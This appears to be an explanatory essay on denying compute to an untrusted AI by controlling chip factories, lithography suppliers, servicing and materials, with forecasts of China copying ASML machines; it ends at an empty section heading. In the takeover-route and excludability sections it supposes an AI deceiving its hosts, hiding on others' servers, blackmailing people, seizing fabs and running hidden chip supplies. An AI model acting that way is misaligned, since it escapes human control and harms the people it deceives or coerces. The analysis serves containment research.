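# Chip factories, robots and raw materials as the last limit on an untrusted AI's compute

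## Why would denying an AI compute come down to controlling factories?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from data centres that each use thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic AI models need. Compute denial is a proposal for containing an untrusted AI, one whose goals or conduct the people responsible for it have reason to doubt. Those people would keep the AI from getting the chips and electricity it needs to run, copy or improve itself. Much of the reasoning behind the proposal comes from policy literature about companies and countries, and one difficulty is working out how much of that reasoning applies to software.

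A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy for almost nothing. Running the model takes a processor, which must do an enormous number of multiplications and additions with those numbers for each word of output, and computing capacity in use for one user isn't available to another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case on the contrast between data, algorithms and trained models, which spread easily, and chips, which are physical objects with a limited output. Chips also need power. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running nonstop, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. If an AI sent its weights to a thousand servers, it could still run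 only as many copies as the chips in those servers could support.

The number of chips an AI needs depends on what it is trying to do. Sastry and colleagues estimated that running a single copy of a model took perhaps a few dozen chips in 2024, while training an advanced model typically took tens of thousands. It would therefore be much harder to deny enough compute to an AI that only needed to keep one copy running than to one that needed to train a successor.

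### The argument in five premises

Factories come into it because chips wear out and because the world keeps making more of them. Take away an AI's chips, and the question becomes where it could get others. Close the factories, and the question becomes who could build new ones. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. An untrusted AI needs chips, and needs many of them to grow.
2. The people containing it can locate the chips that already exist, or limit what runs on them.
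3. New chips come from a small number of fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers.
4. Fabs need machines that very few firms can make.
5. An AI cannot yet make those machines itself.

If all five are true, whoever controls the chip factories and the firms that equip them can limit how much compute an AI will ever have.

Khan (2021) applied an earlier version of this reasoning to China. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported chips by refusing to sell it the tools and materials for making its own. Khan called these inputs chokepoints, meaning steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can stop everything after them. The analogy with an AI is imperfect. China had engineers, mines and power stations and mainly lacked the tools, while an AI on a rented server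 has none of these. But an AI could copy itself over a network or hide inside somebody else's data centre, which a country cannot do.

Each premise could turn out false. An AI needs many chips with present software, but software improves. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cost is not the same as chip count, but if the number of chips needed fell at a similar rate for long enough, a dangerous AI would fit on hardware that nobody could round up.

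There is some hope of locating existing chips, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most AI chips also sit in data centres, which, as the April 2026 post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* points out, are hard to hide because they need so much energy and cooling. But Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip used as the common unit) were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of that country's compute. If smugglers can move that many chips past a government that is trying to stop them, any register of the world's chips will miss some.

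TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all new leading-edge chips. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips are made through a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and were roughly 6% of the total in 2025. The claim that only a few fabs matter would no longer hold if more such chains appeared, or if older process nodes (earlier generations of chipmaking technology, named by a nominal size in nanometres) turned out to be good enough for an AI willing to use more electricity.

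Among chipmaking machines, the tightest bottleneck is in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers with light. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require. This would no longer be true if someone copied the machines or if fabs could make those chips without them. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that some analysts thought substitutes could work, with a significant loss of efficiency.

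Only the last premise is stated as true just for now. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities they would need to sustain themselves without people. Those abilities range from mining quartz to operating lithography machines to building power stations. She also thought it more likely than not that AI systems would have them, and the necessary machinery, within ten years.

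Some of these failures would do more damage than others. If a dangerous AI needs only a handful of chips, the other four premises hardly matter. If some chips stay hidden, the AI can use them only until they wear out. A rival fab or toolmaker would be one more supplier to bring under control, which may be politically hopeless but is the same kind of problem as before. If an AI could build the machines itself, there would be no supplier left to pressure.

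### What happens after supply stops

Controlling chip factories doesn't remove the chips that already exist, but it can stop new ones from arriving. After that, the number of working chips falls only as existing ones fail, so it matters how fast they fail.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Sellers had delivered about 20 million, but some were still awaiting installation. If all supply stopped and 15% of the remaining chips failed each year, the 16 million would fall to 13.6 million after one year, 11.6 million after two, 7.1 million after five and 3.2 million after ten. That failure rate implies an average life of a little under seven years, at the upper end of the five to seven that the research group AI Impacts gives for this kind of chip.

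This decline is slow. A decade after the last fab closed, the world would still have nearly twice the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the same Epoch AI estimate. The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. After ten years, 1.7 million chips would remain if 20% failed each year, and 9.6 million if 5% did.

The immediate effect of a cut-off is to stop growth. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of that year had been added during it. Two more years of tripling would take a stock of 16 million to 144 million, while a two-year cut-off would reduce it to 11.6 million, about a twelfth as much. Growth was still fast in October 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months.

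Growth also makes chips seem shorter-lived than they are. Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of all Nvidia computing power about four years after its introduction, but this happens mainly because newer chips add so much more. After a cut-off, no newer chips would be added, and old chips that a company would otherwise have scrapped as uneconomic would be worth keeping.

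An untrusted AI's stock of chips stops shrinking once new chips arrive as fast as old ones fail. If 15% fail each year, a hidden supply of 150,000 chips a year is enough to keep a million running indefinitely. A cut-off that blocks 99% of a very large flow may therefore still leave the AI with plenty of chips.

Whether halting chip production is enough depends on whether the chips that would make AI dangerous already exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, proposed a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips because those chips may not exist yet. In that case, they argued, a halt to production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control of existing chips, though its effectiveness depends on how soon governments enact it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as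 you'd think*, argues that if AI advances fast, the location of the chips that matter is already settled, and policy on fabs takes a decade to work, too late to change it. The two disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. But with the stock of chips tripling in a year, it becomes harder each year to rely on the dangerous chips not existing yet, which is presumably why *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes removing existing chips as well as factories.

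### Four properties of compute, and whom they bind

Most of this thinking goes back to the February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, and they were asking how governments could oversee AI developers. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and talent) and held that it was easier to govern because of four properties:

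- *Detectability.* Large-scale AI takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with power demands to match. The paper cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.
- *Excludability.* Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable or the power.
- *Quantifiability.* Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
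- *Supply chain concentration.* A few firms dominate several of the key steps, and newcomers cannot add supply quickly.

Quantifiability helps almost only with human buyers, because it lets a regulator write a threshold into law and check who has crossed it. Being easy to measure does not hinder an AI that ignores the law. Detectability also applies mainly to human projects that apply for permits and sign contracts with power companies. An AI would risk detection if it tried to assemble a large data centre of its own, but not if it ran quietly on a small part of someone else's. Sastry and colleagues conceded that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running inside, and that individual copies of a model are extremely hard to trace.

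Excludability, an owner's ability to cut off access to a chip, would constrain an AI only if the owner notices a problem and wants to act. Unplugging a chip stops whatever is running on it, however clever, and the paper argued that an owner can easily expel hackers after detecting them. But an AI that has deceived its host, or that makes its host a great deal of money, avoids exclusion without touching the hardware.

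Supply chain concentration involves both legal leverage and the difficulty of the work itself. Because there are so few sellers, a handful of governments can refuse to license a sale, which works on anyone who has to buy. The work is also hard to replicate. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and an AI would face the same obstacle as a country, at least until it could do the work faster. Of the four parts, this difficulty is the only one that doesn't depend on people remaining vigilant.

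### Three routes to new chips

An AI that wanted new chips could take over existing chip factories, get people to run them for it, or build its own. Discussions of AI takeover often don't distinguish between these routes, although the defences against them have little in common.

An AI that took over a fab, by hacking or by force, would bypass every export licence, because no chips would be sold. But the plant would still need constant deliveries and attention. AI Impacts stresses that much of the knowledge involved is tacit, held by engineers and passed on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that seized the building but lost the staff might make very few chips. The main defences are the owners' ability to shut the plant down and the suppliers' ability to stop deliveries.

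Working through people is different because the factory staff stay. The AI might order chips through a front company, persuade a government that more fabs are in the national interest, or blackmail someone. AI Impacts allows that an AI could persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but considers this much harder than winning over a chosen few, because it would need all of them. A commenter on the post objects that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overstates the obstacles. That seems right here, because fab workers already make chips for whoever pays, and the AI would have to win over only the people who place the orders. ASML's monopoly is also no obstacle to a customer that ASML is willing to supply. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee both go further and take seriously a society in which people with cameras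 and earpieces carry out an AI's instructions.

An AI faces the full difficulty of chipmaking only if it builds its own fabs, and it needs far more than fabs. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the requirements: robots and chips to replace human labour, fabs to make the chips, refined silicon and machine tools for the fabs, and energy and roads for all of it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human labour before there are fully autonomous robot factories. If that order is right, an AI could get chips through people well before it could make any alone.

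Engineers have had terms for an industry that builds itself since at least a 1980 NASA summer study of self-copying factories on the Moon, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can make. The seed is the first set of machines from which a self-copying industry would grow, and the doubling time is how long that industry takes to double its productive machinery. The factory in a later design, *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), makes its simple machines on site but gets most of its complicated machinery from Earth, so whoever ships that machinery can stop the factory's growth. Compute could be denied to an AI in the same way, because chips and the tools that make them would probably be among the last things such a factory could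 make for itself.

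## What does it take to make an AI chip, and where can supply be cut off?

An AI chip starts as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. A furnace drives off the oxygen by heating the quartz with carbon, which leaves silicon about 98% pure. This is still far too impure for a chip, so chemical plants convert it into a liquid compound, distil the compound and turn it back into solid silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A wafer maker melts this silicon, pulls a single large crystal out of the melt, saws the crystal into discs 300 millimetres across, called wafers, and polishes them.

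The fab then builds up the circuits in dozens of layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, lists the steps for a single layer:

1. A deposition machine lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer.
2. A coating machine covers the film with photoresist, a material that changes where light hits it.
3. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist.
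4. Baking and developing fix the pattern, leaving photoresist in some places and bare film in others.
5. Reactive gases etch away the bare film.
6. For some layers, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Engineers call this doping.
7. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer.

The fab inspects the wafer throughout production. Optical instruments work at production speed and check that each layer lines up with the one below. Electron-beam instruments are slower but find smaller defects. ASML says turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. Khan's figure of more than 1,000 steps covers the whole supply chain, including chip design and the production of tools and materials.

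At this point the fab has a processor, but an AI accelerator also needs memory. Running a model means moving its weights from memory to the processor over and over, so the memory has to be very fast and very close. To make this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, memory makers grind their chips thin, stack eight or more of them and connect them with copper wires that run vertically through the silicon. A packaging plant then saws up the processor wafer, throws out the chips that fail testing and mounts each good one beside several memory stacks on a slab of silicon, whose wiring is much finer than a circuit board's. This last stage also involves lithography, and in 2025 ASML shipped its first machine designed for packaging.

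### How an EUV machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and no ordinary lamp or laser produces it. ASML's *Light & lasers* describes how the company's machines make it. A generator shoots out droplets of molten tin at 70 metres a second, each about 25 microns across, roughly a third of the width of a hair. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only about 1.4 millimetres apart.

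Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) reported that only a few percent of the laser's energy becomes EUV light, which is why the laser had to deliver more than 20 kilowatts. Stray fragments of tin would ruin the collector, the large mirror that gathers the light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that a flow of hydrogen and oxygen turns the fragments into gaseous compounds and carries them away. Even so, the collector needs replacing after well over a year of use. ASML is still extending this design. It demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in April 2025, and according to heise online's *EUV Lithography* it is moving to 100,000 droplets a second with three laser pulses each.

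Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light travels through a near-vacuum, and mirrors replace the lenses used in older machines. Each mirror has over 100 layers and is so smooth that, if it were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be one millimetre tall, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

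The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, a plate that carries one layer's pattern at several times its final size. The light bounces off the mask, and more mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The light covers only a narrow strip of the pattern at any moment, so the machine sweeps the mask through the light in one direction while the wafer moves in the other. The mask has farther to go, so it must move faster. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 15 g for the mask and 5 g for the wafer, which must stay synchronised to the nanometre. Sensors measure the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second.

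A lithography machine, usually called a scanner, prints the same pattern in almost 100 places on each wafer. While it prints one wafer, it measures the next on a second table. ASML's main EUV model of 2025 prints 220 wafers an hour.

Fabs use EUV only for the finest layers of the most advanced chips. For most layers they use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength, so a fab with EUV machines still needs DUV machines to make a chip. The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which shine 193-nanometre light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

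### The resolution formula

The smallest feature a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, and ASML gives 0.25 as its physical limit. With typical values for k1, the two kinds of machine come out as follows:

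- EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 14.3 nm
- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 40.0 nm

ASML specifies slightly better resolutions of 13 nanometres for its standard EUV machine and 38 nanometres for immersion DUV. These correspond to k1 values of about 0.32 and 0.27.

DUV performs well given that its wavelength is 14 times longer than EUV's. This is partly because the water allows a numerical aperture above 1, and partly because of decades of work to lower k1. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an array of 4,000 small mirrors that shapes the light before it reaches the mask, and software that distorts the mask's pattern so that the printed image comes out right.

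Lowering k1 further would gain almost nothing. At k1's limit, immersion DUV would print features of 35.7 nanometres, only 6% smaller than it prints now, and a standard EUV machine would print features of 10.2 nanometres. ASML has also raised the aperture of its newest EUV machines to 0.55, which improves the resolution to 8 nanometres, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*.

### Getting finer lines out of DUV

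The formula limits how closely a single exposure can pack lines, but a fab can expose the same layer more than once. The fab can print every second line, etch those lines, coat the wafer with fresh photoresist and print the missing lines in the gaps.

In another method, the fab deposits a thin film over the printed lines, etches the film until it remains only along their sides, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thinner lines in place of each original, and repeating the process gives four. Chipmakers call all of these methods multiple patterning.

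Immersion DUV can produce chips at the 7-nanometre node by using multiple patterning. Despite the name, that node's tightest wiring has lines about 20 nanometres wide, roughly half the width of the narrowest lines one DUV exposure can print. TSMC began commercial production at this node in 2018, before it used EUV machines in mass production.

A leading-edge process that relies on these extra passes needs up to twice as many exposures in total, takes longer to develop and leaves smaller margins for error, according to the trade article *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. Each additional exposure requires another mask and another round of coating, developing and etching, so a fab needs more machines to make the same number of chips.

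Errors also accumulate. If a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, 61% of chips still work after 500 steps and 55% after 600. This calculation leaves out the hardest part, which is lining up the separate passes. If the second set of lines lands slightly to one side, every gap in the layer has the wrong width.

These costs can rule out DUV for a company that has to compete with TSMC on price. They would matter less to an untrusted AI that was willing to pay any price for chips, as long as it could get enough scanners.

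### Who supplies what

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, shipped 48 of them and 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, up from 44 and 129 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines. It planned to raise both by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring them to about 110 and 220. In October the company warned that even this would not meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026). Refusing a customer therefore costs ASML little revenue now, because another customer will buy the machine.

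Immersion DUV machines have a second supplier, the Japanese firm Nikon. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026) puts ASML's market share at 98.7%, while Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives Nikon 9%, using data from about 2021. Nikon sells few machines by either estimate, but it knows how to build them and could presumably build more if ASML stopped selling.

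ASML itself buys in about 80% of its parts and materials. It has roughly 5,100 suppliers, and one EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. Many of the suppliers make things that other firms could also make. A few do not:

- Zeiss, a German firm, makes the optics. The subsidiary responsible for the EUV mirrors works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it.
- TRUMPF, also German, makes the laser that hits the tin, as described in TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*.
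- Cymer developed the light source, and ASML bought the company in 2013.

The AI Futures Project says ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML lists its dependence on a few single-source suppliers among the risks it discloses to investors.

Some of ASML's inputs come from China. When China restricted exports of certain rare earth elements in 2025, ASML's main concern was the magnets in its machines. It had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers. China suspended the restrictions for a year. Even so, a coalition that wanted to control chipmaking would also have to secure its own supplies.

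Lin's figures for fab tools other than lithography come from the Supply Chain Explorer, a public database. They also date from about 2021, so the exact shares will have changed since.

| Input | Main suppliers and market share, about 2021 |
|---|---|
| Machines that coat wafers with photoresist | Tokyo Electron and Screen, Japan: 96% |
| Advanced masks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% |
| Plasma deposition machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research, United States: 91% |
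| Etching machines for conductors | Applied Materials and Lam Research: 84% |
| Etching machines for insulators | Tokyo Electron 60%, Lam Research 36% |
| Chip design software | United States: 96% |
| Wafer handlers | Japan: 88% |

Most of these tools come from the United States and Japan, so Dutch export licences alone do not control chipmaking. Any fab, including a secret one, needs all of these tools, so a government could stop it by blocking the supply of any of several of them.

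Besides TSMC, the big buyers of EUV machines are Samsung and Intel. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they are expanding fast. In the last quarter of 2025, memory makers ordered €7.4 billion of lithography machines, more than processor makers did, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Current AI processors are of little use without HBM, so memory plants are as good a place to cut off supply as processor fabs.

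Photoresist comes mainly from Japanese firms. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for DUV photoresists and have barely started research on EUV photoresists. The supply of gases is less concentrated. DUV lasers run on mixtures that contain argon, krypton and fluorine, and industrial gas companies in many countries separate argon and krypton from air. Purifying them for chipmaking takes skill, but no single firm or country could withhold them for long.

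### Machines that keep needing their maker

A scanner cannot run for long without servicing. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. That includes improvements customers could do without, such as faster exposure, as well as upkeep, such as maintaining the collector mirror in every EUV machine.

Kotasthane (2026), in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*, argues that controlling servicing matters more than controlling new sales. Kotasthane was responding to the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would ban both selling DUV machines to China and servicing those already there. Chipmaking tools degrade rapidly without constant maintenance, Kotasthane writes, so a servicing ban would steadily reduce the value of every ASML machine in China.

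ASML's machines can last for decades with maintenance, but that is weak evidence about how long they would last without it. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of a model from the early 1990s. To keep that model running until at least 2035, ASML has a special programme in which engineers redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts that their retired colleagues understood.

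How much help a fab needs from ASML probably depends on the machine. Customers can do some servicing themselves or hire other firms, which ASML lists among the risks to its revenue. For older DUV machines, that may be enough to keep production going for years. A fab with EUV machines would be worse off, because ASML and its contracted suppliers are the only commercial source of the specialised parts.

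AI may reduce the need for ASML's engineers. ASML (2026) reported that in early pilots with the French AI company Mistral, AI diagnosis found certain faults more than 70% faster and was as accurate as the engineers. An AI that had seized a fab might therefore work out what was wrong with a scanner, but it would still need a replacement mirror if that was the part that had failed.

A ban on spare parts and materials would reduce chip supply sooner than a ban on new machines. Existing fabs could keep running without new lithography scanners, and growth in supply wouldn't slow for more than a year, because a new production line takes that long to go from receiving a scanner to selling its first chips. Without spare parts and materials, existing fabs would produce less as soon as their stocks ran out. For photoresist, that could happen within months because it spoils. Even then, wafers already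 past their last lithography step would still be made into chips. Closing the packaging plants would stop the supply of finished accelerators soonest.

### Testing for a chokepoint

Khan chose chokepoints for a policy aimed at one country. To keep an input from an untrusted AI, which might work through any number of buyers, four conditions matter:

- *Few suppliers.* A handful of governments can then agree to withhold the input and check that firms comply.
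- *No substitute.* Otherwise the fab switches to something else.
- *A long time to copy.* A cut-off lasts only until somebody outside the agreement learns to make the input.
- *Visible trade.* Inspectors need to notice when a unit goes astray.

EUV machines meet all four criteria. Only ASML makes them, and the only substitute in commercial use is DUV with multiple patterning, which becomes impractical below the 7-nanometre node. They took decades to develop. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than $150 million, and ASML ships about 50 to 65 a year, so the company and its government can know where each one goes.

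One EUV scanner can print millions of AI processors a year. At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner that never stopped would make about 1.9 million exposures a year. If each processor needs 20 EUV layers and 60 large processors fit on a wafer, that is enough for 96,000 wafers, or 5.8 million processors. If the scanner stood idle half the time and half the processors were defective, 1.4 million would remain, more than nine times the 150,000 a year needed to keep a hidden stock of a million running. The owner would still need every other tool in the fab and a supply of parts. But if a regime lost track of even one complete production line, it would lose most of the protection it was meant to provide.

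Supply is harder to cut off for immersion DUV machines than for EUV machines. Their production is nearly as concentrated and they are nearly as hard to copy (the AI Futures Project takes the mid-2030s as its starting point for when China might manage it), but trade in them is harder to track. ASML ships more than twice as many of them as EUV machines, and owners resell lithography machines they no longer want. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Withholding new machines would not affect those, so servicing matters a great deal for DUV machines.

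Photoresist has few suppliers and no substitute, and it takes a long time to learn to make. It is hard to track, though, because it is a bottled liquid that hundreds of legitimate fabs buy all the time. A smuggler could divert some without attracting much notice. But a fab uses it up continually and cannot store it for long, so the smuggler would have to succeed again every few months.

Wafer handlers are not a chokepoint, even though Japan's 88% share is larger than any country's share in advanced masks. Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make it. If Japan stopped selling, those countries could expand production. The same is true of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, which are relatively simple even though their production is highly concentrated.

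Chip design software is a poor place to cut off supply for a different reason, which is that software is much easier to transfer than a machine. Losing the licences would hurt a country's chip industry, because American companies hold 96% of the market and few rivals could replace their products quickly. But an AI able to break into a chip designer's network could copy the programs along with the designs. Customs officers would have nothing to intercept, and the owner may never find out because the original would still be in place.

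## How long does it take to copy chipmaking machines that are withheld?

China provides the best evidence of how long it takes to copy a withheld machine. In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese buyer, and no EUV machine has entered China since. Controls on immersion DUV machines came later and have always had gaps. China's main state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and lithography is an explicit target.

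China's progress so far depends on the type of machine. Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In etching and film deposition, the share had passed 40%. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, earned more than four times as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020. So American and Japanese dominance in some types of machine had already weakened within a few years of 2021. In lithography, the domestic share was only 18%, and most of that was equipment for packaging or for older kinds of chip.

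SMEE, a Shanghai firm, has been trying to build DUV machines with state backing since 2002. It had a 90-nanometre prototype in 2011 but has sold very few machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had checked the home-grown machines, but that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

### A forecast from ASML's own history

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and The Substrate, which published the forecast, estimated when China would catch up. They started by assuming that China would take as long as ASML did.

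The forecast's first milestone is the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. The second is the same for Chinese EUV machines at 5 nanometres and below. The word "commercial" matters because a machine can work for years before a chipmaker can use it profitably. ASML's EUV machines, for example, could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

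The forecasters calculated the date in two ways. First, they took the number of years the world's chip industry had needed to go from early development to commercial production, and added it to the year China started. Then they found the ASML machine most similar to China's best machine of 2025, and added the number of years ASML had needed from that point on.

| Starting point | Immersion DUV at 7 nm | EUV at 5 nm |
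|---|---|---|
| Start of Chinese development, earliest date | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2015 + 23 = 2038 |
| Start of Chinese development, latest date | 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| China's machines of 2025, earliest date | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 12 = 2037 |
| China's machines of 2025, latest date | 2025 + 11 = 2036 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

SMEE began in 2002 and produced its first, simpler DUV machine in 2011. For EUV, a 2015 industrial plan made the technology a national goal, and Huawei and others began serious work around 2021. In 2025, Yuliangsheng, a company with ties to Huawei, had a 28-nanometre DUV prototype. The forecasters judged this prototype similar to what ASML had in 2007. This leads to a starting estimate of the mid 2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

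One company's history is weak evidence, and relying on ASML's could make the estimate for China too long or too short. ASML had to find out what worked, trying xenon as the source of its EUV light before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. But Nikon and Canon also tried to make EUV machines and never produced a commercial one, so a base rate taken from ASML alone leaves out the chance of failure. The AI Futures Project gives other reasons to adjust its dates. Chinese firms can hire ASML's people and steal its documents, but their suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or TRUMPF had, and their chipmakers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or some other step has spoiled a wafer.

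Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. Commercial use of the EUV machines might still not come until the late 2030s, since ASML's own EUV machines spent 13 years in the pre-commercial stage.

### Five machines in 2026

About a month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a Chinese state-backed company had started making immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which was founded in August 2023 and has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. By 30 July, Aishengna had delivered the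 first five machines and fabs were validating them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

The forecast still holds as worded, even though ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days. Five machines on trial are not large-scale commercial use. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025.

The forecast had already expected Yuliangsheng's machine to go into production around 2027 and to resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2009. ASML began selling a machine capable of 7 nanometres six years after that introduction, and TSMC was using immersion DUV for commercial production at that node after nine years. Adding those intervals to 2026 gives 2032 and 2035. The forecast used the same method and got a range of 2033 to 2036, so the news moves the estimate about a year earlier.

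It would matter more if the machine turned out to be better than the forecasters supposed. Tom's Hardware reports that it can reach 7 nanometres with multiple patterning. Outsiders can't check this because Aishengna hasn't published the machine's speed or its overlay, which is how accurately one exposure lines up with the last. For comparison, ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres. Analysts at JPMorgan likewise said in July that a handful of machines is little evidence of yield or of reliability over thousands of wafers.

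The change in customers casts doubt on at least the later dates in the forecast. The AI Futures Project had named chipmakers' willingness to use domestic scanners as one of the most useful things to watch, since a toolmaker improves its machines by seeing them run on real wafers. SMEE lacked such customers for two decades. Now three leading chipmakers are due to receive machines, and Chinese rules require fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity at home. A fab that may lose access to ASML also has a reason to accept a worse machine, and Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher quoted in Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, thinks the export controls themselves created the business case.

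The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV than the forecast. Its analysts expect China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. This is an easier milestone, because a machine can sell in volume for 28-nanometre chips long before it works well for 7-nanometre chips. Still, if UBS is right, 2032 looks like a better guess than 2038 for the harder milestone.

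It is less clear how much of this is copying. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supplier delays held 2026 output to about five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Zeiss made the projection lenses in the flagship Chinese machine, although Zeiss says that ASML is its only customer for such optics. A country that assembles scanners around foreign lenses has learned a lot, but its production stops when it runs out of lenses. SMEE said in November 2026 that over 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer fabs were domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but the remainder could still include the lens.

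Market share is the wrong measure for containing an AI, because a number of machines too small to matter much to ASML could supply enough processors, if those machines can make 7-nanometre chips at all. Suppose 20 Chinese machines each expose 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the rate of ASML's best, and stand idle half the time. They would make about 8.8 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs around 110 exposures when a fab has only DUV. If each wafer holds 60 large processors and only one in five works, the 20 machines would produce more than 900,000 working processors a year, six times the supply needed to keep a hidden million running. This estimate assumes that the fab has every other tool it needs and that the machines line up their exposures well enough for 7 nanometres, which nobody has shown.

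### EUV light, but no chips

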